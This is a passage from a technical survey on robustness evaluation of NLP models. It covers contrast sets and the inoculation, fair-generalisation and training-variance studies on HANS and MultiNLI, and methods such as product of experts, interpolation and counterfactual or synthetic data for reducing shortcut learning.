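The baseline is NABERT, a version of BERT that can count, add and subtract. Dua and colleagues trained it on all seven datasets, so the low scores in this table can't be failures on unfamiliar data. One cause is that it's hard to train a single model on all the datasets. When they mixed the datasets at random, NABERT lost some of what it had learned from one dataset as it trained on others. Changing the mixture during training raised scores by 3 to 4 points on several datasets, but they stayed well below those of models built for one dataset. On DROP's test set, NABERT's F1 was 21.9, less than half of NAQANet's.

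Only the rewritten questions differ from the training data. The program used five rules:

| Rule | Original question | Rewritten question | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert Choice | Which player scored more field goals, David Akers or John Potter? | Which player scored more field goals, John Potter or David Akers? | David Akers |
| More Wrong Choice | Which year ushered in the largest Pesos note, 1944 or 1945? | Which year ushered in the largest Pesos note, 1942 or 1945? | 1945 |
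| Implication | When did Ribault first establish a settlement in South Carolina? | Who established a settlement in South Carolina in 1562? | Ribault |
| No Answer | Which permanent works did Flavin install in 1996? | Which permanent works did Giovanni Muzio install in 1996? | None |
| SEARs | What did historians compare to the Coptic language? | What'd historians compare to the Coptic language? | hieroglyphs |

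Semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs) make small changes to wording or grammar that should not change the meaning. The Implication rule writes a new question that includes the original answer and asks for a different fact. A model that correctly answers either "When did Ribault found the settlement?" (1562) or "Who founded the settlement in 1562?" (Ribault) should also be able to answer the other.

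Automatic rewriting can produce nonsense, so Dua and colleagues read 50 rewritten questions for each combination of rule and dataset, or all of them if there were fewer. They counted a question as good if it was understandable, made sense and had the right new answer, and they required at least 90% of the questions to be good. No Answer failed on ROPES, with 11 good questions out of 50, and Implication failed on DROP, with 36 out of 50. More Wrong Choice failed on both datasets where it produced any questions, so it doesn't appear in the results. The results do include Invert Choice on DuoRC, although only 18 of its 22 questions (82%) were good.

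These are NABERT's exact match scores:

| Dataset | Original questions | Invert Choice | Implication | No Answer | SEARs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 68.03 | 56.25 | 46.74 | 0.0 | 56.53 |
| NewsQA | 29.34 | – | 23.35 | 0.02 | 21.34 |
| Quoref | 34.49 | – | 32.91 | 0.0 | 34.84 |
| DROP | 19.09 | 40.23 | – | 0.0 | 16.97 |
| ROPES | 40.03 | 24.08 | – | – | 14.05 |
| DuoRC | 25.65 | 27.27 | 30.30 | – | 21.51 |

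On SQuAD, NABERT's exact match is 21 points lower on Implication questions than on the original ones. But its score of 68.03 on the originals covers all 10,570 questions, while the rule produced only 875 new ones. A fair comparison would use the original versions of those 875. On DuoRC, the score rises by almost 5 points, perhaps because the rule works only on questions with a simple structure, and those are easier to begin with. If the same is true of SQuAD, rewriting the questions lowers NABERT's exact match there by more than 21 points.

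The comparison is even less useful for Invert Choice. NABERT's score on DROP rises from 19.09 to 40.23, but most of DROP's original questions require a calculation, whereas the rewritten ones offer two possible answers. Picking one at random would score about 50. NABERT scores lower than that on DROP and much lower on ROPES, so it must often give an answer that isn't one of the two options. The figure for SQuAD comes from 16 questions.

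SEARs gives the clearest evidence that wording matters, since all the SEARs questions that Dua and colleagues checked were good. NABERT could answer "What was the theme of Super Bowl 50?" but not "So what was the theme of Super Bowl 50?" Scores hardly changed on Quoref and DROP but fell by 26 points on ROPES. Questions that fit many rules count for more in the rewritten set, because the program often made several versions of one question, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

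The near-zero scores on No Answer questions probably have little to do with rewriting. NABERT could answer "impossible", but it evidently almost never did so correctly, even on the version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions written by people. It scored 33.7 on that development set, and a model that scored 68.0 on the answerable half and zero on the rest would get 34.0 overall.

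## Whether the data, the model or chance explains a failure

BERT trained on MultiNLI gets nearly half of HANS wrong. MultiNLI may contain too few examples of the relevant syntax, BERT may be bad at learning that syntax from any data, or that training run may have produced an unusually poor model by chance. The first problem requires different data, the second a different network, and the third only another training run.

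Schlegel and colleagues distinguish an architecture, the design of a network, from a model, one network of that design trained on particular data. A low score applies only to the model tested, so to blame the architecture, a researcher has to show that the design still fails with better data and over repeated training runs.

### Training on a few of the test's own examples

Liu and colleagues proposed a check called inoculation by fine-tuning, by analogy with a vaccine. They take a model trained on the original dataset and continue its training on a small dose of challenge examples, at most 1,000. Training stops when the score on the original development set has failed to improve for five passes through the data. Then they score the model on the original test set and on challenge examples it hasn't seen. They describe three outcomes:

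1. The gap closes and the original score holds. The architecture can learn what the test requires, so the original training data probably lacked it.
2. Neither score changes. The architecture has trouble adapting to the challenge examples.
3. The original score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. Something in the challenge data conflicts with the original data, such as different label proportions or a cue that only one of them contains.

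They tried this on five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests, with ESIM and Decomposable Attention trained on MultiNLI, and on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, with two reading comprehension models, BiDAF and QANet, trained on SQuAD:

| Challenge set | Challenge score | Original score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 100 examples close over 90% of ESIM's gap | Holds | 1 |
| Negation | 100 examples close over 90% of ESIM's gap | Holds | 1 |
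| Spelling | Little change | Holds | 2 |
| Length mismatch | Little change | Holds | 2 |
| Numbers | Gap closes with 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (Decomposable Attention) | Falls substantially | 3 |
| Misleading sentences | 400 examples close over 60% of BiDAF's gap | Falls by 7% | 3 |

The word overlap and negation tests each add one fixed phrase to every hypothesis. A model can learn to ignore that phrase from a hundred examples, but so few, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, are hardly enough to teach it much about logic. This supports the suspicion that ESIM failed these tests largely because the phrases were unfamiliar.

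The second outcome is harder to interpret. ESIM's gap on the length test started at only 2.5 points, so there was little to close. On the spelling test, a version of ESIM that also reads individual letters did no better, so missing entries for misspelled words are not the only problem. But a thousand misspellings cover few of the possible ones, and a larger number might have worked.

In the number test, a model can raise its challenge score by learning rules about "more than" and "less than" that are wrong for most other text and would lower its original score. Similarly, BiDAF could have learned to ignore the last sentence of every passage, as it apparently did when Jia and Liang retrained it. In ordinary SQuAD passages, that sentence sometimes contains the answer.

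Liu and colleagues' choice of learning rate, which controls how far each example changes the model, may also have affected the results. They reported results for the rate that gave the best challenge score. A lower rate might have closed less of the gap and done less harm to the original score, so whether a result counts as the first or third outcome depends partly on this choice. The choice also makes the second outcome more convincing, because even the most favourable rate didn't help.

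The method also fails when nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, so Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test, which contains only contradictions.

Other researchers have found the third outcome with a stronger model. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports results for RoBERTa on an entailment dataset whose premises are tables. After fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples, RoBERTa did better on examples altered in the same way and worse on the original test sets. Reading comprehension has had less attention, as *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) points out.

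### The phenomenon or the template

If fine-tuning closes the gap, the model has learned to handle examples built the same way as the challenge set. To test whether a model has also learned something more general, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues trained models on one version of a phenomenon and tested them on another (*Diversify Your Datasets*, 2019).

Their two phenomena were dative alternation (the choice between "lend Italy some land" and "lend some land to Italy") and number comparison (as in "more than 7 years" and "less than 5 years"). They took sentences from MultiNLI, replaced parts with slots, and had crowdworkers suggest six ways to fill each slot. Combining the suggestions gave 91,000 dative pairs from 28 templates and 602,000 number pairs from 30.

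BERT trained only on MultiNLI scored 50.8% on the datives, with 99.9% on entailments and 2.3% on contradictions. The contradictions come from deleting the thing lent, so that "promised to lend Italy some of their land" becomes "promised to lend Italy". This pair is arguably neutral, but BERT nearly always answered "entailment", which is wrong either way. On the number pairs it scored 39.8% and almost never answered "neutral".

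Rozen and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on these examples and tested it on templates it hadn't seen. With up to 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on contradictions rose to about 90%, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 2%. The number pairs took about 10,000 examples, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by up to 6.5%. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, both results suggest that the original training data lacked examples of these kinds.

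The 10,000 examples are far more than the 100 that ESIM needed for the stress test on numbers, even though BERT is the stronger model. Rozen and colleagues gave each premise 22 hypotheses with different phrases and numbers, so the phrases alone don't determine the label and a model has to take some account of the numbers.

The next experiments changed one property at a time between training and test. For datives, sentence structure mattered. A model trained on short, simple sentences did worse on long, complex ones than a model trained on complex sentences. Changing the verb made little difference, so BERT hadn't just learned facts about individual verbs such as "lend".

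The number pairs gave nearly the opposite result. After 3,000 examples, a change in sentence complexity lowered the score by at most 3.2 points. But when BERT was trained on numbers from 30 to 49, it did well on that range and stayed below 70% on 60 to 79 and on 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. Twenty numbers make 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would include each pair about 50 times. BERT could have memorised which number in each pair is larger, as Rozen and colleagues suggest.

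They conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers, which contradicts the diagnosis from inoculation alone. The result shows that BERT hadn't learned a general rule for comparing numbers, but it's weaker evidence that BERT couldn't learn one, because the fine-tuning data doesn't show how 60 compares with 79. Even a learner that compared numbers digit by digit would have seen only 3 and 4 in the tens place.

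### What makes a generalisation test fair

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a failed test counts against a model only if the training data was sufficient for the generalisation the test requires. They make this condition precise for problems in which the answer for a whole can be computed step by step from its parts.

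Their simplest example uses eight logical sentences of the form "if A then B". A is "true" or "false", and B is "true", "false", "not true" or "not false". Four of the sentences are for training:

| Training sentence | Value of B | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| If true then false | False | False |
| If true then not false | True | True |
| If false then not true | False | True |
| If false then true | True | True |

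The training data gives the truth value of each sentence and of each of its parts. These four sentences show what "not" does to both truth values, and what "if ... then" does to all four combinations of them. A learner can therefore work out the value of a new sentence, "if true then not true". The third row shows that "not true" is false, and the first shows that "if true then false" is false. Without the third row, a learner could not rule out that "not" always gives "true".

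Under the general definition, a training set is fair if a simple learner can use it to solve the task perfectly. The learner is given the structure of the problem and memorises the output of each step for every input the step receives in training. It succeeds if every step has appeared with every input that can reach it. A fair test is difficult because it can still combine the steps in new ways.

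Geiger and colleagues built an entailment dataset to this standard. Its sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not" with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock", provided that large rocks exist. The researchers replaced the English words with artificial tokens, so that models would not need to know word meanings, and labeled the sentence pairs with an automatic theorem prover. The models trained on 500,000 pairs, with labels for the relations between matching phrases as well as between whole sentences.

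| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| Tree network, one sentence at a time | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| Recurrent network, one sentence at a time | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Tree network, both sentences together | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| The same with a more flexible way of combining phrases | 99.9% | 90.3% |

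The three labels are equally common, so the four standard models at the top beat guessing, but they do worse than a program that simply counted negative words would. In this dataset, an entailed pair always contains an even number of negative words and a contradictory pair an odd number. A program that used this count to choose between those two labels, and never answered "neutral", would score about 67%.

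Geiger and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture. Doubling the size of the word vectors made almost no difference, and the only models that did well combine the two sentences phrase by phrase. This is strong evidence about these networks, but training data that is "fair" by the paper's definition may still have been insufficient for the standard models. The definition is based on a learner with built-in information about how the parts of the two sentences fit together. The two successful networks also have this structure built in, while the standard models had to learn it from the data. The artificial words also ruled out pretrained embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show how BERT would have done.

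By this standard, Rozen and colleagues' test on new number ranges is unfair, at least if we count only the fine-tuning data. BERT's pretraining text no doubt contained numbers like 60 and 79, but nobody can say whether it contained enough of them for the model to learn their order. A fairer test would hold out particular pairs of numbers but keep every number, and every pair of digits in each position, in the training data.

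### One hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times to measure how much chance affects the results. Every run used the same pretrained weights, data and settings. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's matched development set. On HANS they did equally consistently on the entailed pairs, but not on all of the others:

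| Pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, entailed | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
| Overlap, not entailed | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, not entailed | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The single BERT model in the paper that introduced HANS scored 16% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, one standard deviation below this mean. The paper's main conclusion still holds, since even the best of the 100 runs did little better than guessing. Its comparisons between types of sentence are less reliable, because accuracy on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager" ranged from 4% to 76% across the runs.

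Chance doesn't explain every failure, though. None of the 100 runs scored above 4% on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers". The cause must be something the runs share, which here includes the training data, the architecture and the pretrained weights.

The models also agreed closely on MultiNLI itself, where any two gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the development pairs. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on 526. Some of those 526 pairs have questionable labels. It is unclear why the models failed on others, such as the entailment from "Clearly, yes" to "Obviously, the answer is yes".

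Training runs can agree on MultiNLI and differ on HANS because the rules they learned give the same answers on almost all the training data. A model that treats complete word overlap as entailment and one that checks who did what to whom give different answers on only 0.07% of training pairs, those with complete overlap but no entailment.

The development set doesn't make it any easier to tell them apart. If such pairs are equally rare there, it contains about seven of them. The best and worst of the 100 runs differ by 1.2 points, or about 118 pairs, so the effect of seven pairs would be too small to detect among the other differences.

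McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to local minima, settings of the weights from which no small change reduces the training error. Many minima probably have about the same training error but correspond to different rules. The starting weights and the order of the examples determine which minimum a training run reaches.

Repeating a run with new random seeds doesn't capture every source of variation. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained the same kind of BERT model ten times and got an average of 52% on HANS, compared with 57% for the 100 earlier runs. Both sets of runs averaged 84% on MultiNLI. Overall scores on HANS vary by about two points between runs, so an average of ten should be within a point or so of the true mean. An unnoticed difference in the code or settings probably caused most of the five-point gap.

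### Why tests built from templates vary more

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, did fewer runs on many more tests, training several models, including ESIM, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, ten times each. Scores on MultiNLI, SNLI and the Hard part of SNLI were stable, but the highest and lowest scores for the same model differed by about 4 points on HANS and about 10 on the number stress test.

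To find out why, they split the variance of a model's accuracy into two parts. Let N be the number of test examples, and let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first term measures how much the answers to individual examples vary between runs, and the second measures how much the answers to different examples vary together. Suppose a test has 100 pairs and a model gets each pair right in half of its runs. If the pairs vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is 5 points. If the model gets all the pairs right or all of them wrong in each run, the score is always 0% or 100%, and the standard deviation is 50 points.

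These are the results for BERT. The last two columns are the square roots of the two terms (ignoring the sign of the second), to put them on the same scale as the scores:

| Test | Standard deviation | From individual examples | From examples changing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Glockner and colleagues' test | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
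| Number stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| SQuAD | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD with misleading sentences | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

BERT's answers to individual HANS pairs contribute even less variance than its answers to individual MultiNLI pairs. Almost all the instability comes from groups of pairs whose answers change together, and on HANS those groups match the templates. Thirty thousand pairs built from 30 templates therefore provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent pairs would.

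Reasoning about numbers doesn't seem to be unstable in itself. BERT's standard deviation was only 0.66 on the EQUATE tests that use numbers from real text. Results on the number stress test may vary so much because a few rules about "more than" and "less than" cover most of its pairs, so learning a different rule in one run changes hundreds of answers at once.

The more a model's score varies between training runs, the larger the difference between two models must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If each model is trained once and its score has the same standard deviation as BERT's on the number test, 3.76 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.76, or 5.3 points. Two equally good models could easily score 8 points apart. With ten runs each, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores falls to 1.7 points.

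A model's score on a challenge set also depends on when training stops. Developers normally save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at several stages of training and keep the one with the best development score. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on MultiNLI and SNLI rose and fell together across checkpoints, with correlations above 0.95, but correlated poorly with scores on challenge sets. Choosing a checkpoint by its development score is therefore a more or less arbitrary choice with respect to challenge set performance.

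As an experiment, they chose BERT's checkpoint using 80% of each challenge set and tested it on the rest. The average score rose from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the number test. But the variation between runs hardly changed on HANS, and the standard deviation on the word overlap test rose from 0.88 to 2.70.

### Whether one test predicts another

A researcher who has ruled out an unlucky run may still have picked an unrepresentative test. Boglioni and colleagues examined whether a model that improves on one out-of-distribution test also improves on others.

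Correlating the scores directly would be misleading, because a model that gets better at the task in general usually improves on every test. They therefore used partial correlation. At each checkpoint, they recorded the in-distribution score and the score on every other test. For each of those tests, they fitted a curve that predicts its score from the in-distribution score, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The result, called the residual, is how much better or worse the model did than predicted. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their residuals.

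Here is an invented example with four checkpoints and straight-line predictions:

| In-distribution | Test A | Predicted A | Residual A | Test B | Predicted B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 | 50 | +1 | 38 | 40 | −2 |
| 70 | 54 | 55 | −1 | 52 | 50 | +2 |
| 80 | 59 | 60 | −1 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| 90 | 66 | 65 | +1 | 68 | 70 | −2 |

The raw scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.94, but the residuals have a correlation of −1. Whenever the model does better than expected on A, it does worse than expected on B.

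Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned four OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and three OLMo2 models, with 7 to 32 billion. They trained each on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MultiNLI, three times each. They then tested each model on the other dataset and on SciTail, RTE, HANS, ANLI, PAWS and WNLI, a small set of pairs about what a pronoun refers to. They removed neutral pairs to reduce the effect of different labelling rules, so guessing scores 50%.

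The largest OPT and OLMo2 models, trained on 128 SNLI examples, rank differently depending on the test set. They are close on MultiNLI, where OPT scores 86.0% and OLMo2 84.1%. OPT leads 76.8% to 60.7% on SciTail, but OLMo2 leads 69.6% to 49.7% on PAWS. Using only SciTail or only PAWS would therefore give a misleadingly clear answer about which model generalises better.

The partial correlations followed no consistent pattern, and even their sign could differ between models. They didn't become stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI rather than MultiNLI made little difference.

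Some of this inconsistency may come from the tiny training sets. With 128 MultiNLI examples, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored only 61.2% on MultiNLI itself, so it had barely learned the task. The OPT models trained on 128 examples all averaged between 46% and 51% on PAWS. If a model is guessing throughout training, its residuals are mostly noise, and whether they correlate positively or negatively with anything else is a matter of chance. The result might differ for models trained on all of SNLI or MultiNLI, or for tests on which every model does clearly better than chance.

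Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether OPT's and OLMo2's pretraining data included the test sets. But small training sets can't fully explain the disagreement between tests. Zhou and colleagues trained their models on far more data, and the models' scores on different challenge sets still correlated poorly, even without a correction for in-distribution accuracy.

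## Training methods that narrow the gap

A training method that raises a model's score on one challenge set may not raise it on others. Researchers have designed many methods around a cue they already knew about and then tested them on a challenge set that targets that cue. A developer also needs to know whether the gain carries over to test sets that differ from the training data in ways nobody planned for.

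Training on several reading datasets, or on a few examples from the test set, requires access to that additional data. Most of the methods below start from a single dataset and change either the training loss or the examples themselves.

### Training alongside a model that sees only the cue

In a product of experts, a developer first trains a weak model that sees only the cue, such as a classifier that reads only the hypothesis. The main model then trains in combination with it. For an input x, the combined probability of a label y is

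p(y|x) = p_main(y|x) p_cue(y|x) / Σₖ p_main(k|x) p_cue(k|x)

where the sum over all labels k makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model, so as to raise the combined probability of the correct label. At test time, the developer removes the cue model and uses p_main alone. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer proposed a version of this method in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), as did He, Zha and Wang in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019).

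The main model computes its probabilities from a score for each label. Let p(k|x) be the combined probability of label k for example x. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the combined probability of the correct label, its derivative with respect to the main model's score for label k is p(k|x) − 1 if k is correct and p(k|x) if it isn't. Training on an example therefore changes the main model less when the combined probability of the correct label is higher.

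For example, 88% of SNLI hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions. Suppose the cue model gives such a hypothesis a probability of 0.88 for contradiction and 0.06 for each of the other labels. The main model hasn't learned anything yet and gives each label one third, so the combined probabilities equal the cue model's. Here is how strongly each pair pushes the main model's score for contradiction:

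| Correct label | Share of pairs | Ordinary training | With the cue model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 88% | Up 0.67 | Up 0.12 |
| Entailment or neutral | 12% | Down 0.33 | Down 0.88 |
| Average push | | Up 0.55 | 0 |

Ordinary training teaches the main model to predict contradiction whenever "sleeping" appears. With the cue model attached, the training updates towards and away from contradiction cancel out for this word, so the main model doesn't learn to favour contradiction from the word alone. It can still learn from whatever distinguishes the 88% of examples labelled contradiction from the other 12%, such as a premise in which someone is taking a nap.

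The method should cost some accuracy on SNLI itself, because "sleeping" really does predict contradiction there.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared several such methods using BERT trained on MultiNLI. These are average accuracies over five runs, except that the last column gives the combined score of Yang and colleagues' GLUE-X collection for models trained on MultiNLI:

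| Training method | MultiNLI | HANS | Stress tests | GLUE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 68.7 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 | – |
| Weak general model | 83.8 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 68.9 |
| Interpolation | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.5 | 71.5 |

Training with a product of experts raised the score on HANS by 7.3 points and lowered it on MultiNLI by 1.1. It didn't help on Naik and colleagues' stress tests, most of which involve other weaknesses. The average HANS score of BERT trained in the ordinary way differs by more than 7.3 points between studies, so comparing methods across papers is unreliable.

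The developer also has to know or guess the cue. A hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap between the two sentences, so combining it with the main model would do little about the shortcut that HANS tests. An alternative is a small general model, on the assumption that a weak learner will pick up shortcuts and little else. In the table, this did slightly better on HANS than the product of experts and also left the stress test score about the same. However, a weak model can fail on a pair for other reasons, such as a rare word or a wrong label.

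### Mixing in examples that break the shortcut

Korakakis and colleagues' own method, interpolation, also begins with a small model trained on the same data. They treat the training pairs that it gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcuts. The main model turns each pair into a vector before choosing a label. For a pair x that the small model got right, they pick a random exception x′ with the same label and mix the two vectors:

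z = (1 − λ) f(x) + λ f(x′)

Here f(x) is the vector for x, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so x always contributes at least half. The main model must use z to predict the label that the two examples share. For example, z might combine an entailed pair that has complete word overlap with an entailed pair that has few words in common. Mixing them makes the overlap less prominent in the vector but keeps what the two pairs share as entailments.

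This method gave the best HANS score in the table and lowered the MultiNLI score by only 0.3 points. It also raised the stress test score by 3.6 points and the GLUE-X score by 2.8. GLUE-X is a good check because it consists of ordinary datasets that nobody built to expose a particular shortcut. The gain on GLUE-X was much smaller than the 13.2 points on HANS.

It is less clear how well the method finds exceptions. Korakakis and colleagues report that their small model picked out 95% of the known exceptions in MultiNLI. That figure doesn't count the other pairs the model picked out, so a model that got every pair wrong would score 100%.

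Another experiment, in which 5% of the training labels were made wrong, needs repeating. Ordinary BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 41.8%, and the interpolated model's fell to 64.8%. People already disagree with about 8% of MultiNLI's labels, so it would be strange if making another 5% wrong halved a model's accuracy.

### Counterfactual pairs written by people

A developer can also add training examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer, without changing the objective. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues had people edit existing examples as little as possible so that the correct label changed. Suppose the premise "A man is playing a guitar" contradicts the hypothesis "A man is sleeping". Changing the premise to "A man is napping beside a guitar" makes the same hypothesis an entailment. With both pairs in the training data, "sleeping" no longer predicts either label.

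*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the results on out-of-distribution tests as disappointing, particularly for complex tasks. Joshi and He (2022) blamed a lack of variety in the edits. An editor can change a label by adding a negation, changing a quantity, replacing a word or deleting a phrase. If most editors choose negation, a model trained on the new pairs learns about negation but little about the other kinds of edit.

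Fan and colleagues argue that counterfactual pairs can even make a model ignore useful evidence. They analysed a simple linear classifier with two labels, which weights each feature by how much its average differs between the labels. An editor leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so in a full set of pairs the unedited features are equally common under both labels and get a weight of zero. This is the intended result for cues, but any useful feature that the editor left unchanged also gets a weight of zero.

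Let e be the total strength of the useful features that editors change, u that of the useful features they leave alone, and r that of the cues. The ideal classifier would use e and u and ignore r. A classifier trained on the original data uses all three, and one trained on counterfactual pairs uses only e. Their cosine similarities to the ideal classifier are

original data: √[(e² + u²) / (e² + u² + r²)]

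counterfactual pairs: √[e² / (e² + u²)]

If all three strengths are 1, the similarity is 0.82 for the original data and 0.71 for the counterfactual pairs, so the pairs make the classifier worse. If the cues are twice as strong, the similarity drops to 0.58 for the original data but stays at 0.71 for the pairs, so the pairs help. The calculation shows how correctly labelled counterfactual data can do harm, although a real language model isn't a linear classifier with neatly separate features.

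Fan and colleagues add two terms to the training objective. One encourages the model to use features that predict the label in both the original and the edited data, and the other keeps the unedited features of each original example and its edited version similar. They report improvements of 1.0% to 5.9% on out-of-distribution tests of entailment and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative).

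### Counterfactual pairs written by language models

Paying people to edit examples is expensive. In December 2025, Román Jaimes published a method that uses language models to edit them instead. His experiments used ELECTRA-Small, a pretrained model that scored 89.4% on SNLI when given both the premise and the hypothesis, and 61.6% when given only the hypothesis.

He first looked for two-word phrases that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is" and "is sleeping", and sampled training pairs containing any of the top 20. GPT-5-mini then edited each premise to change the label and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, it added "inside" to a premise about two boys jumping on a trampoline, which changed the label for the hypothesis "The boys are outside" from entailment to contradiction. Two language models checked the results, and he kept only the pairs that both accepted.

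This left 14,631 new pairs. He continued ELECTRA's training on these and their originals, along with an equal number of random SNLI pairs that changed on each pass through the data. The test consists of 468 original pairs from SNLI's validation set and their edited versions. Consistency is the share of originals for which the model labels both versions correctly:

| Training | SNLI accuracy | Test accuracy | Consistency |
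|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then the new pairs and their originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then the same with random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

A hypothesis-only model has a consistency of zero because the two versions share a hypothesis but have different labels, so hypothesis cues alone can't explain the higher consistency. Adding random SNLI pairs also prevents most of the loss on SNLI.

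Román Jaimes tested the method only on SNLI and on pairs made by his own procedure, so the consistency figures don't show whether it helps on text from other sources. The training and test pairs also share other patterns. None of the edited pairs is neutral, so a model can score higher on them by answering "neutral" less often. The checking models were told to assume that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene. SNLI's workers had no such rule, so some of the gain may come from learning it. A test on HANS or MultiNLI would help show whether the gain extends to other data.

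### Synthetic data from many domains

Language models can also write entire examples. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used such examples to cover many more kinds of text than the five genres in MultiNLI's training data. They gave a language model 18 sample texts from eight domains, had it suggest new domains, and chose 38 by hand, including recipes, legal documents, song lyrics and support forums.

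The model then wrote premises in each domain, some of them a paragraph long. A second model, trained on MultiNLI to write a hypothesis and a label for a given premise, completed the examples. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of 500. At least two agreed on a label for 490, and the synthetic label matched the majority label on 80.4% of those.

The finished dataset has 684,929 pairs. Hosseini and colleagues tested it with TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets for judging whether a text, such as a summary of an article, is consistent with its source. None of the models had trained on TRUE. Each score is the percent chance that a model ranks a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one, so guessing scores 50. WANLI is an entailment dataset that a language model and crowdworkers wrote together.

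| Training data | T5, 60 million parameters | T5, 770 million | T5, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| All three | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Synthetic | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The synthetic data helped the smallest model a lot. For the largest, it was no better than three existing datasets combined, though it is probably cheaper to produce. Synthetic data made specifically for judging consistency worked better, with the largest model scoring 88.1, so broad data didn't fully replace examples of the target task.

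Broader subject matter also helped little on ANLI, which is difficult in a different way. The largest model scored 57.9% on it after training on the synthetic data, compared with 55.4% after training on MultiNLI and 73.4% after training on ANLI itself. Hosseini and colleagues varied the domain and length of the premises, but the model that wrote the hypotheses was trained on MultiNLI and could have learned that dataset's cues too.

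### Whether synthetic data reinforces a shortcut

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether synthetic data strengthens the overlap shortcut. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to classify MultiNLI pairs and another to write new ones, then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of the new pairs. If synthetic data strengthens the shortcut, scores should rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS.

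The experiment used six classifiers, which had started with between 0 and 391,722 MultiNLI pairs. The predicted pattern appeared clearly only in the one that started with 20,000. The classifier trained on all of MultiNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss didn't grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. Adding real MultiNLI pairs usually raised accuracy on HANS more, or lowered it less, than adding synthetic ones.

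The composition of the data may explain why the effect was so weak. These are the pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis:

| | Real MultiNLI | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairs | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Share of these that are entailed | 90% | 92% |

Such pairs are more than twice as common in the synthetic data, but the shortcut is only slightly more reliable there. Exceptions to it are therefore also about twice as common, at 0.12% of all pairs instead of 0.06%, so a model sees more evidence against the shortcut as well as for it.

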